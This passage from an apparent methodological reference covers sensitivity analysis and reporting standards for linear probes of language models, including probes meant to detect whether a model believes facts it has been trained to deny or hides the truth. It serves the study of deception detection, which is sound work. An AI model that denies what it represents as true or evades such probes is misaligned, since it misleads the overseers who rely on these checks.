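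rate of change of the average of g = covariance of g with d log p(θ | a)/da

where the covariance is over the posterior. If increasing a makes the prior favour parameters for which g is large, the average of g rises. Analysts usually approximate a posterior with a few thousand random samples, and they can estimate the covariance from those samples without fitting the model again.

Power-scaling is a practical version of this check, which Kallioinen, Paananen and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Detecting and diagnosing prior and likelihood sensitivity with power-scaling*. They raise the prior to a power α close to 1. A power above 1 strengthens the prior and a power below 1 weakens it. For a normal prior, this divides the standard deviation by √α. They do the same to the likelihood, where a power of 2 is like having observed every data point twice. They estimate the new posterior by reweighting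 the existing samples, then measure its distance from the original. They treat a score of 0.05 or more as a sign of sensitivity, which for a standard normal posterior means that changing α by a factor of two shifts the mean by about 0.3 standard deviations. The combination of results suggests a cause:

| Sensitive to the prior? | Sensitive to the likelihood? | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | The data dominate, as most analysts hope |
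| Yes | Yes | The prior and the data conflict |
| Yes | Little or not at all | The data say little compared with the prior |

In one example, they predicted body fat from 13 measurements, including age, weight and wrist size, and gave every coefficient the same normal prior. Only the coefficient for wrist size was sensitive to the prior. Wrist size varies much less than the other measurements (its variance was 0.83, compared with 102.65 for the abdomen), so it needs a larger coefficient to have the same effect, and the shared prior was pulling that coefficient towards zero. After they rescaled the priors, the estimate changed from −1.45 to −1.86 and the sensitivity disappeared. An analyst who fits a probe to unstandardized activations with a single penalty makes the same kind of assumption.

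Kallioinen and colleagues also simulated 1,000 small datasets for logistic regression. Sensitivity to the prior was high when a line could separate the two classes perfectly or almost perfectly. Linear probes of language models usually separate their training data perfectly, so analysts should expect most of them to show high sensitivity too. For complicated models, Kallioinen and colleagues recommend checking the sensitivity of predictions or other quantities of interest instead of individual parameters.

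If power-scaling the prior barely changes the posterior, this shows only that the posterior isn't sensitive to that type of change. Power-scaling has no effect on a flat prior, and it can't move a prior's centre without also changing its shape. It can also miss a problem if the analyst monitors the wrong quantity. For example, with the 100 pairs of prompts and t = 1, squaring the prior moves the estimated difference only from 0.248 to 0.245, but the Bayes factor from the same data reverses when t goes from 1 to 10.

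The two-input probe is more worrying because a local check of its average score would find almost no sensitivity to the prior. With the same prior variance for both weights, the average score for the conflicting case is −0.98. Power-scaling the whole prior changes both variances by the same factor, which changes the spread of the scores but leaves the average at exactly −0.98. Halving only the variance of the confound's weight moves the average to −0.96. Yet the average becomes zero if the variance of the concept's weight is 100 times that of the confound's, which is equivalent to standardizing the inputs.

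Maroufy and Marriott (2015), in *Local and global robustness in conjugate Bayesian analysis*, found a milder gap of this kind in a problem with 15 observations. They searched a family of priors that shared the base prior's mean and differed mainly in their tails. The worst prior moved the estimate by 1.2 posterior standard deviations. When they went as far as the family allowed in the direction that initially changed the estimate fastest, the estimate moved by 0.56.

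### Features that stay undecided

Robust Bayesian analysis can also sort neurons into three lists, instead of producing a single list of selected neurons as an L1 penalty does. Basu and colleagues developed a method for regressions with many candidate inputs. The analyst chooses a range for α, the prior probability that each input matters. An input is active if the posterior odds that it matters are above 1 for every α in the range, inactive if they are below 1 for every α, and indeterminate otherwise.

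When the inputs are uncorrelated and the noise level is known, the posterior odds that an input is active are the prior odds, α/(1 − α), times a factor that measures the evidence from the data. The posterior odds always rise with α, so the analyst needs to check only the two ends of the range. If α is between 0.05 and 0.95, the factor must be above 19 to conclude that an input is active and below 1/19 to conclude that it is inactive. If α is between 0.05 and 0.12, the threshold for active is still 19, but any factor below 7.3 is enough to conclude that the input is inactive.

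Basu and colleagues tested the method on simulated datasets with 100 inputs and 50 observations. They compared a wide range for α with a narrower one based on a preliminary analysis of the same data. The table shows the datasets with the fewest and the most truly relevant inputs.

| Inputs that matter | Range of α | Active | Inactive | Indeterminate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.05–0.95 | 8 | 0 | 92 |
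| 10 | 0.05–0.12 | 9 | 90 | 1 |
| 60 | 0.05–0.95 | 1 | 0 | 99 |
| 60 | 0.16–0.34 | 10 | 70 | 20 |

On the first dataset, every classification made with the narrower range was correct, and the one indeterminate input did matter. On the other dataset, 60% of the inputs mattered, but the preliminary analysis had suggested a range of 16 to 34%. As a result, 36 of the 70 inputs classed as inactive did matter. The wide range avoided this mistake but left nearly every input undecided. Basu and colleagues also used a different prior for effect size with each range, so the difference in results may not be due to the range alone.

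Neurons that nearly duplicate each other, like many of those in the reanalysis of hallucination neurons, would often be indeterminate. Suppose the data show that at least one of three such neurons carries a signal, and that any combination of them fits equally well. Each neuron's posterior probability of mattering is then 0.35 if α = 0.05 and 0.95 if α = 0.95, so all three are indeterminate. But at least one of them carries the signal for every α, so a researcher could report that with confidence and leave open which neurons are responsible.

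### Removing a few examples

A conclusion can also depend too much on a few data points. In 2020 Broderick, Giordano and the economist Rachael Meager proposed a method for finding the smallest share of the data whose removal would reverse a result. Trying every subset would take far too long, so they estimate how much the result would change if they gave slightly less weight to each data point in turn. They then add up the largest of these effects until the total is enough to reverse the conclusion, and refit the model without those points to confirm the reversal. In a study of small loans in Mexico with about 16,500 households, removing a single household changed the sign of the estimated effect on profits.

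The test measures what share of the data an analyst would have to remove to reverse the sign of the average, which a p-value doesn't measure. If the differences for the 100 pairs of prompts follow a normal distribution, that share is about 14%, or 14 pairs. With 10,000 pairs and an average difference of 0.025 instead of 0.25, z would still be 2.5 and the p-value would be the same, but removing about 0.9% of the pairs would reverse the sign. Collecting more data of the same kind wouldn't raise that percentage, because it depends on the size of the effect relative to the spread of the data.

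Sensitivity to a few examples isn't always a defect. In the two-input example with 100 training examples, only the single counterexample separates the concept from the confound. It is therefore the most informative example in the dataset, even though removing it can reverse the score for the conflicting case. An analyst who finds such an example should check its label carefully and look for more like it. Conversely, a probe trained on fully aliased data could pass the test easily, because every subset of the data is aliased too.

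### Brittleness

Robust Bayesian analysis becomes useless if the set of priors is too large. In *On the Brittleness of Bayesian Inference*, Owhadi, Scovel and Sullivan (2015) describe theorems showing that this can happen even with sets that look restrictive. They call an inference brittle if tiny changes to the prior and the model can produce almost any posterior value.

Suppose an analyst wants to estimate the mean of an unknown distribution on the interval from 0 to 1, and specifies a prior for only the distribution's first k moments (the averages of X, X² and so on up to Xᵏ). A longer paper by the same researchers, *Brittleness of Bayesian Inference Under Finite Information in a Continuous World* (2018), proves that if the measurements are precise enough, the possible posterior estimates of the mean cover almost the whole interval. This holds for any k and any number of observations.

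A second theorem covers models that differ from the analyst's own by no more than a small amount in the probability of any event. Wallstrom and Higdon (2013), in *Is Bayesian inference "brittle"?*, explain it with a family of smooth curves on the interval from 0 to 1, each with a mean of θ, and four observations at 0.15, 0.20, 0.28 and 0.40. A uniform prior on θ gave a posterior mean of 0.26, close to the true value of 0.30. They then cut a very narrow notch at each observation out of every curve with θ below 0.99. The notches hardly changed each curve's probabilities, but they made the observed data impossible under the altered curves. Only the curves with θ of at least 0.99 were left, so the posterior mean was above 0.99, even though the chance of four observations at or below 0.40 is about 10⁻³⁸ when θ = 0.99.

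Wallstrom and Higdon object that nobody could write down such a model before seeing the data, because they wouldn't know where to put the notches, and that nobody would believe it afterwards. In a longer report, *Brittleness and Bayesian Inference*, Wallstrom concludes that priors that depend on the observed data in this way aren't valid.

Owhadi and colleagues reply that the worst priors in a robust Bayesian analysis always depend on the data, so this objection would rule out the whole method. They are right that the critic in the contamination bound also chooses q after seeing the data, but that critic can only move probability between hypotheses whose predictions are already fixed. The notches change what the hypotheses predict, which goes well beyond a disagreement about how plausible the hypotheses are.

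Owhadi and colleagues also argue that learning and robustness conflict. In one example, the highest possible value of the estimate is 0.5 before the data arrive. They then require every distribution in the set to give the data a probability within a factor of α of some reference value. The highest possible posterior value becomes

1 / (1 + 1/α²)

The upper limit is 0.5 for α = 1, 0.8 for α = 2 and 0.99 for α = 10. When α = 1, every distribution makes the data equally probable, as happens when two readings of a probe are perfectly aliased, so nobody can learn anything from the data and the range stays the same. If the tolerance applies separately to each observation, small errors accumulate, and a tolerance of 1% gives an upper limit of 0.88 after 100 observations.

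In a review for *Mathematical Reviews*, Evans replies that real measurements have limited precision, so every real statistical problem is finite. If the strange behaviour disappears in the finite version, Evans blames the generality of the mathematics rather than Bayesian inference. Evans adds that a large enough set of priors always produces extreme results, because it includes priors concentrated on the extreme values. The theorems therefore matter in practice only if someone can justify the set of priors.

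Owhadi and colleagues agree that Bayesian methods are robust when the number of possible outcomes is finite, or when a few unknown numbers can describe everything the analyst doesn't know. In *When Bayesian Inference Shatters*, Owhadi and Scovel (2013) say their results don't mean the end of Bayesian inference, and suggest that analysts assess robustness before seeing the data. In *Wasserman on Wasserman*, Wasserman (2013) listed the brittleness papers among the unanswered challenges to Bayesian inference.

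The notches matter less for most probes, because most probes predict labels with only two values, and lowering the probability of an observed label from 0.9 to almost zero is a large change by any standard. But small errors can still accumulate, because a probe's posterior multiplies the likelihoods of hundreds or thousands of examples. If the assumed likelihoods are all slightly wrong in the same direction, the posterior can be confident and wrong, and varying the prior won't reveal the error.

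### Who decides which priors are reasonable?

None of these methods determines which priors belong in the set. Giordano and colleagues say that the modeller has to decide how much variation in the prior is reasonable, and how much change in the posterior is too much. An analyst who wants a firm conclusion can therefore get one by choosing a narrow set, and a critic can block it by insisting on a wider one.

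Fixing the set of priors before seeing the results limits the analyst's freedom somewhat, because the set can't then be tailored to those results. Choosing it from the data is risky. Basu and colleagues took their narrower ranges from the same data that the method then analysed, and for the dataset where 60% of the inputs mattered, the range excluded the truth. Analysts can also check a prior against the data afterwards. Evans recommends replacing a prior that conflicts with the data. However, Kallioinen and colleagues advise against adjusting a prior repeatedly until the check stops producing warnings, and add that it may be right to keep a prior that expresses real knowledge despite a warning.

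Some hypotheses can be excluded without data. Behaviour can't rule out Armstrong and Mindermann's anti-rational agent, but a set of priors that gave it substantial weight would leave every claim about goals undecided, and few people would object to excluding it. It is much harder to justify excluding the possibility that a truth probe detects popular opinion instead of truth, because a language model might realistically represent popular opinion.

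Another approach is to start from the conclusion and work out which priors would support it. In the illustration with three rival trials, the likelihood ratio is 729. A posterior of at least 0.95 requires odds of at least 19 to 1, so the prior odds must be at least 19/729, a prior probability of about 2.5%. Anyone who thought "truth" at least that likely beforehand should now be at least 95% confident in it, given the same assumptions about the trials. Readers can compare 2.5% with their own prior, so the analyst doesn't have to defend a set of priors for them.

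We can also calculate how much contamination of the prior it would take to overturn a claim. If the claim has a posterior of 0.95 and L/m₀ is 5, a critic would have to replace about 15% of the prior to bring the posterior below 0.5.

Reporting the threshold prior is especially useful when the analyst has a stake in the result, as a company does when it tests its own model for deception. An outside reviewer may not trust the company's priors but can still judge whether a threshold of 2.5% is demanding. On ally trials alone, a posterior of 0.95 requires a prior of 0.95, so only people who were already convinced would accept the conclusion.

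## How should a probe finding be reported?

Outside reviewers can judge a threshold prior, and the prompts, layers and penalties that the analyst tried, only if the analyst publishes them. Several recent papers recommend what to report. Their advice overlaps a good deal, but each paper omits something that has changed conclusions in practice.

### What recent papers recommend

Most papers that give advice on reporting recommend matching each claim to the evidence for it. *Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence* (Gupta, Nutter and colleagues, 2026), which includes the tests of deception probes on sarcasm, distinguishes three levels of evidence. Behavioural evidence establishes what a model does in a given setting. Functional evidence establishes that the behaviour has consequences in realistic use, such as misleading people. Causal-mechanistic evidence establishes why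 the behaviour happens, and it requires interventions and tests of other explanations. Authors who have only behavioural evidence for a claim that a model intends something should weaken the claim.

In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) use a scale from the computer scientist Judea Pearl that runs from correlations, through the effects of interventions, to what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different. On this scale, a probe's accuracy is a correlation. They examined 186 claims in 50 papers and found that about half could be read as stronger than the evidence. That share depends on how they interpreted verbs such as "encodes", which some authors may use non-causally.

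An intervention with good controls can reach the top level of Gupta and colleagues' scale. On Joshi and colleagues' scale, it establishes only that the edit changes behaviour on the tested prompts, because the network may have other ways to produce the same behaviour.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives the most general procedure. Researchers first define a task by specifying the questions an explanation should answer, the kinds of explanation they will consider, and a measure of error. For a truth probe, the questions might be whether each statement in a collection is true, the explanations might be all linear functions of one layer's activations, and the error might be the share of statements misclassified. Researchers then report the best explanation's error, whether other explanations fit equally well, how uncertain the result is, how it compares with null cases, and how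 far the claim extends.

Narrowing the task can't resolve a tie between explanations, because those that fit every question perfectly also fit any subset of the questions, and other explanations may fit that subset too. For example, testing a truth probe only on ally trials, without the rival trials, leaves "true answer" and "prescribed answer" tied.

Other proposals are more specific. For probes that select a few neurons, Cavus and colleagues propose five diagnostics and recommend judging detection separately from localization. They would doubt a claimed location in any of these cases:

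- More than about 30% of the selected neurons have a correlation above 0.7 with a neuron outside the set.
- The average overlap between selections from resampled data is below 0.7.
- Fewer than half of the selected neurons are among the top-ranked ones under an L2 penalty.
- Interventions on the selected neurons do no more than interventions on random neurons from the same layers.
- Selections from different datasets or models hardly overlap.

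Gemma's hallucination neurons failed the first three checks on all three collections of questions, though in one case by only 0.01. Cavus and colleagues say their thresholds are rough guidelines.

Jayabahu recommends training truth probes on both honest and deceptive cases where labelled deceptive cases exist, and reporting results from frozen probes alongside those from refitted ones. Authors should also randomize which letter stands for which answer, and report the model's error rate separately for each correct answer. Without that breakdown, a model that always answers "1" looks as if it lies half the time. Token positions also need care. The marker that opens the assistant's turn is longer in Llama than in Gemma, so "three tokens before the end" can mean a different kind of token in each model.

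Noël recommends publishing the score for every prompt, the score of a direction without content, and all the processing choices. Mahale wants companies to list every defensible option, with a citation for each, before they file a statement about how a model works.

| Proposal | Null or control | Specifications to vary | Test between rival readings | When a claim fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* | Random networks, shuffled labels and others | Seeds, data, analysis choices | Check whether several explanations fit equally well | No general rule |
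| Cavus and colleagues | Random neurons from the same layers | Penalty, resampled data, datasets, models | None | Numerical thresholds |
| Gupta and colleagues | Similar cases that lack the property | Prompts, sampling settings, seeds | List two to five rivals and test them | Weaken the claim |
| Jayabahu | None | Frozen and refitted probes | Train on cases where the labels differ | No general rule |
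| Noël | A direction without content | Prompts and processing choices | None | No general rule |
| Mahale | None | Every listed option | None | Too few specifications agree |

Barez and colleagues add that authors should use the simplest probe unless they can justify a more complex one. This limits how much the probe can compute by itself, but in Othello-GPT a simple probe trained with the wrong labels failed to find the board state. When simple and complex probes disagree, it is safer to report results from both.

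None of these lists requires authors to fix a range of priors in advance or to report the smallest change that would reverse the conclusion. Comparing L1 and L2 penalties comes closest, because they correspond to different priors. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also suggests putting a prior on explanations, but it leaves this to future research and does not specify a range of priors.

### A combined procedure

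The following procedure is this reference's own proposal. It combines the recommendations above with sensitivity analysis and robust Bayesian methods, and nobody has tested it as a whole.

1. State the claim in one to three sentences. Say whether it is about what can be decoded, what is easy to decode, what the network uses, or what it believes or wants. Say which result would contradict it.
2. List two to five rival readings of the probe, such as "what most people say" for a truth probe.
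3. Before seeing any results, fix the admissible specifications and the range of priors. Give a reason for each, and list the main options left out.
4. Run every specification, and run its null comparison in the same way. Publish every result, including failed runs, and the range.
5. Test the probes on cases where the rival readings predict different results.
6. Report the smallest change that reverses the conclusion, whether in a specification, in a prior, or in the share of examples removed.
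7. Give one of the three verdicts below.

"Admissible" here means defensible in advance. As Saraceno and Calcagnì point out, the set doesn't have to contain every combination of choices, because some combinations are invalid, redundant or irrelevant to the question. Specifications that measure different things need separate sets. When Linde and colleagues reanalysed a study of German politicians' language, two of their statistical models estimated different quantities, so they plotted the results separately.

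The same reanalysis shows why a report should include failed runs. One language model failed to classify more than half of the sentences in every specification that used it. The failures were also unevenly spread across political parties, so leaving out the unclassified sentences could have distorted the comparison between them.

| Verdict | When it applies |
|---|---|
| Survives all admissible alternatives | Every specification beats its null in the predicted direction, the claim holds across the range of priors, and the probes pass the tests between rival readings |
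| Holds only under a named assumption | The claim survives if one stated assumption is true, and readers can judge that assumption without knowing the results |
| Not identified | Admissible specifications or priors lead to different conclusions, or a rival reading fits equally well, and no such assumption settles the matter |

The condition on assumptions matters because any result found at layer 17 holds if we assume that layer 17 is the right layer. An assumption such as "lies told on instruction resemble spontaneous ones" can be supported or challenged by separate evidence. If every specification contradicts the claim, the analyst should reject it and can then assess the opposite claim in the same way.

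Two of these verdicts resemble labels that Noël gives to published results, but "survives" has a stricter meaning here. Noël applies that label to the reported rise in evaluation-awareness scores with model size, which had passed only one check.

### Why a majority is not enough

Suppose an analyst studies the reward-trained Gemma model from Jayabahu's game and fits ten probes at the final layer. Nine are trained only on ally trials, with slightly different penalties, and the tenth is also trained on rival trials. The first nine would probably all rank the true bit in reverse on rival trials. Nine of the ten specifications would then suggest that the model had lost or hidden the truth, even though the tenth can read it perfectly.

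The nine probes trained on ally trials share a flaw, so their agreement provides little more evidence than one of them alone. Adding more probes like them would only increase the majority. The tenth probe should count for more because its training data separate two readings that the other nine can't distinguish.

A majority can be appropriate for other questions. Mahale's rule, for example, is meant to check only whether a second analyst would probably file the same statement.

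A reversal should count only if it is larger than sampling error. Suppose a probe's true AUROC is 0.55 under each of six specifications, and each estimate has a standard error of 0.04. A single estimate has about an 11% chance of falling below 0.5 and looking like a reversal. If the six errors were independent, the chance of at least one apparent reversal would be 49%. The analyst should therefore report an interval for each result and retest any isolated reversal on new examples.

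Sometimes the specification that gave a different result contains a mistake, such as mislabelled data. Analysts can then exclude it, but they should report the result both with and without it and say when they excluded it. Otherwise they could too easily look for mistakes only in the specifications that gave unwelcome results.

### A worked report

In this invented example, a company trains a model on internal documents stating that the company's battery can overheat, then trains the model to deny this. Researchers want to know whether the model still believes the documents. The details and numbers in their report are also invented.

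- **Claim:** The model believes S, "this battery can overheat", although it denies S when asked. This is a claim about belief.
- **What would contradict it:** A probe that detects belief ranks S below its negation, or ranks S no higher than it does in the null model.
- **Null model:** A copy of the model that learned the same denials but never saw the documents.
- **Rival readings:** The probe may respond to familiar statements, because S appeared in the documents. It may also respond to the answer that the model is about to give.
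- **Measure:** The share of pairs in which the probe scores a statement above its negation, where guessing gives 0.5. There are 100 paraphrases of S.
- **Tests between readings:** The first test uses 200 common myths that the model rejects when asked, paired with their corrections. A probe for familiarity should prefer the myths. The second uses 200 facts that the model normally states but that a prompt now tells it to deny. A probe for the coming answer should prefer the denials.
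- **Priors:** The probability that a probe trained on ordinary statements detects belief rather than familiarity ranges from 0.2 to 0.8, because earlier studies give some support to both readings.

The researchers fixed six specifications in advance. The last four columns give the share of pairs in which the probe scored S higher, the same share in the null model, and the shares in which the probe scored the correction above the myth and the fact above its denial.

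| Specification | Reason for including it | S | S in null model | Myths | Denied facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Logistic regression on ordinary statements, C = 1, layer 20 | Common default; layer chosen on separate data | 0.84 | 0.49 | 0.31 | 0.90 |
| 2. As 1, with C = 0.01 | The prior on the weights is disputed | 0.82 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.88 |
| 3. As 1, with a difference of means | Ignores covariance and needs no penalty | 0.79 | 0.47 | 0.28 | 0.86 |
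| 4. As 1, at layer 28 | Truth directions can change with depth | 0.76 | 0.48 | 0.37 | 0.81 |
| 5. As 1, with the question reworded | A belief shouldn't depend on the wording | 0.80 | 0.51 | 0.30 | 0.87 |
| 6. As 1, with other myths added to the training data | Separates truth from familiarity | 0.23 | 0.26 | 0.95 | 0.17 |

- **Result:** The share for S ranges from 0.23 to 0.84. Five specifications support the claim and clearly beat the null model, but all five fail the test on myths. Specification 6 passes that test, fails on denied facts, and gives nearly the same result for S in the null model. It probably detects the coming answer.
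- **Uncertainty:** Sampling error is at most about 0.10 either way for S if the paraphrases are independent, and larger if they aren't.
- **Effect of the priors:** The result for S leaves the range at 0.2 to 0.8, because belief and familiarity predict it equally well. The myths settle the question for specification 1. If a belief probe would get 90% of them right and a familiarity probe 20%, then even ten independent myths with three right answers favour familiarity by about 23,000 to 1. The probability of "belief" falls below 0.0002 across the whole range.
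- **Smallest change that reverses the conclusion:** Adding myths to the training data changes the share for S from 0.84 to 0.23. By contrast, the researchers would have to remove 69 of the 100 pairs to bring specification 1 below 0.5.
- **Verdict:** Not identified. No probe passed both tests, so the results for S should hardly change anyone's opinion about what the model believes.

This report would have looked convincing without the last specification and the tests between readings, because the finding was stable across penalties, layers and wordings and disappeared in a closely matched null model.

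The obvious next experiment is to train a probe on ordinary statements, myths and denied facts together. The researchers should label it exploratory, because they thought of it after seeing the results, and then test the probe on new examples. If the probe passed both tests and preferred S only in the original model, the claim might hold under the stated assumption that denials learned in training resemble denials the model makes when instructed to. That is a substantial assumption, since Cooney found that lie detectors did much worse on trained lies than on prompted ones.

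A claim about a goal would need different labels and tests. To claim that the model has the goal of increasing battery sales, the researchers would need cases where that goal conflicts with the user's instructions, with the role the model is playing, and with habits rewarded in training. They would also need to test situations where the goal might be inactive, and check whether changing the proposed representation of the goal changes the model's choices in the predicted way. Even then, they would be making an assumption about how the model turns goals into actions, and they should state it in the verdict.

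### Objections

The most practical objection is the extra computation. Much of it is light, because an analyst can store the activations once and fit many probes to them. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that several null comparisons need at most one more pass through the network. Noël's main results, on ten models, took about six hours on one consumer graphics card.

Collecting new data and building matched null models take more work, and labelled examples of lies may not exist. An analyst who lacks these can still report that the data don't distinguish between the competing interpretations.

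People can also manipulate the set of specifications. Linde and colleagues imagine an analyst who computes the mean of a billion observations a million times, each time leaving out a different point near the mean. The results would agree almost perfectly but establish very little. Such padding doesn't help under the three verdicts, because they don't depend on how many specifications agree.

The opposite tactic is a greater danger here because a critic needs only one bad specification to block a claim. Linde and colleagues recommend that independent experts check the list before anyone runs the analysis, ideally as part of a registered report, where reviewers assess the plan in advance. Analysts can also use a positive control to exclude any probe that can't separate obvious truths from obvious falsehoods, without knowing what that probe implies about the disputed claim.

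Automated checks might make some of this reviewing easier. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) proposes grading claims on a scale from A to E, and describes a tool that uses a language model to check whether a written explanation contains evidence for each item on a list. The tool could catch a missing control, but it may miss a badly chosen one because it checks only the written explanation.

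Strict requirements could discourage exploratory work. Barez and colleagues think probing is most useful for generating hypotheses, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* exempts exploratory studies from its framework. Gupta and colleagues accept such studies as long as their authors label them as exploratory and don't present the results as confirmed. This seems right, and an exploratory study doesn't need a verdict.

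A related worry is that demands for more evidence can delay action, as happened with tobacco and fossil fuels. Gupta and colleagues reply that weak evidence can justify monitoring, further investigation and incident reporting. A finding labelled "not identified" may still be true, and a possible sign of deception may deserve a response before anyone knows what the probe detects.

Finally, the field could agree on one standard method, so that results no longer depend on each analyst's choices and studies are easier to compare. But it is hard to know which choices to standardize. In Mahale's study of circuits, the methods of disabling connections and of altering the input together explained 78.8% of the variation in circuit size, and the measure of success explained 0.7%. Circuit size was still a poor guide to what to standardize, because fixing the measure of success lowered the flip rate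 by 14 percentage points, and fixing the method of disabling connections lowered it by only 3.

Sensible rules can also fail to help. Noël considered excluding the first and last layers from the search for the best layer because they behaved oddly. On new prompts, the estimated effect on reliability was anywhere from −0.283 to +0.244, so Noël dropped the recommendation. More fundamentally, researchers who use the same method will make the same errors.

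### A minimum version

A small study can use a shorter procedure:

1. Write one sentence stating the claim and one stating what would contradict it.
2. Name the two most plausible rival readings.
3. Choose three specifications in advance: the usual one, one with a different penalty or type of probe, and one with different training prompts or labels.
4. Compare each with a text-only classifier and a direction without content.
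5. Collect about 30 varied cases on which the main rival reading predicts the opposite result.
6. Publish all the scores and give a verdict for these three specifications only.

Thirty independent cases are enough to detect a large difference. A probe with chance accuracy (50%) will get between 10 and 20 right about 96% of the time, while one with 80% accuracy will get at least 21 right about 94% of the time. A smaller difference needs more cases. If the researchers can't find any cases that distinguish the readings, they should claim only that something correlated with their labels can be decoded.
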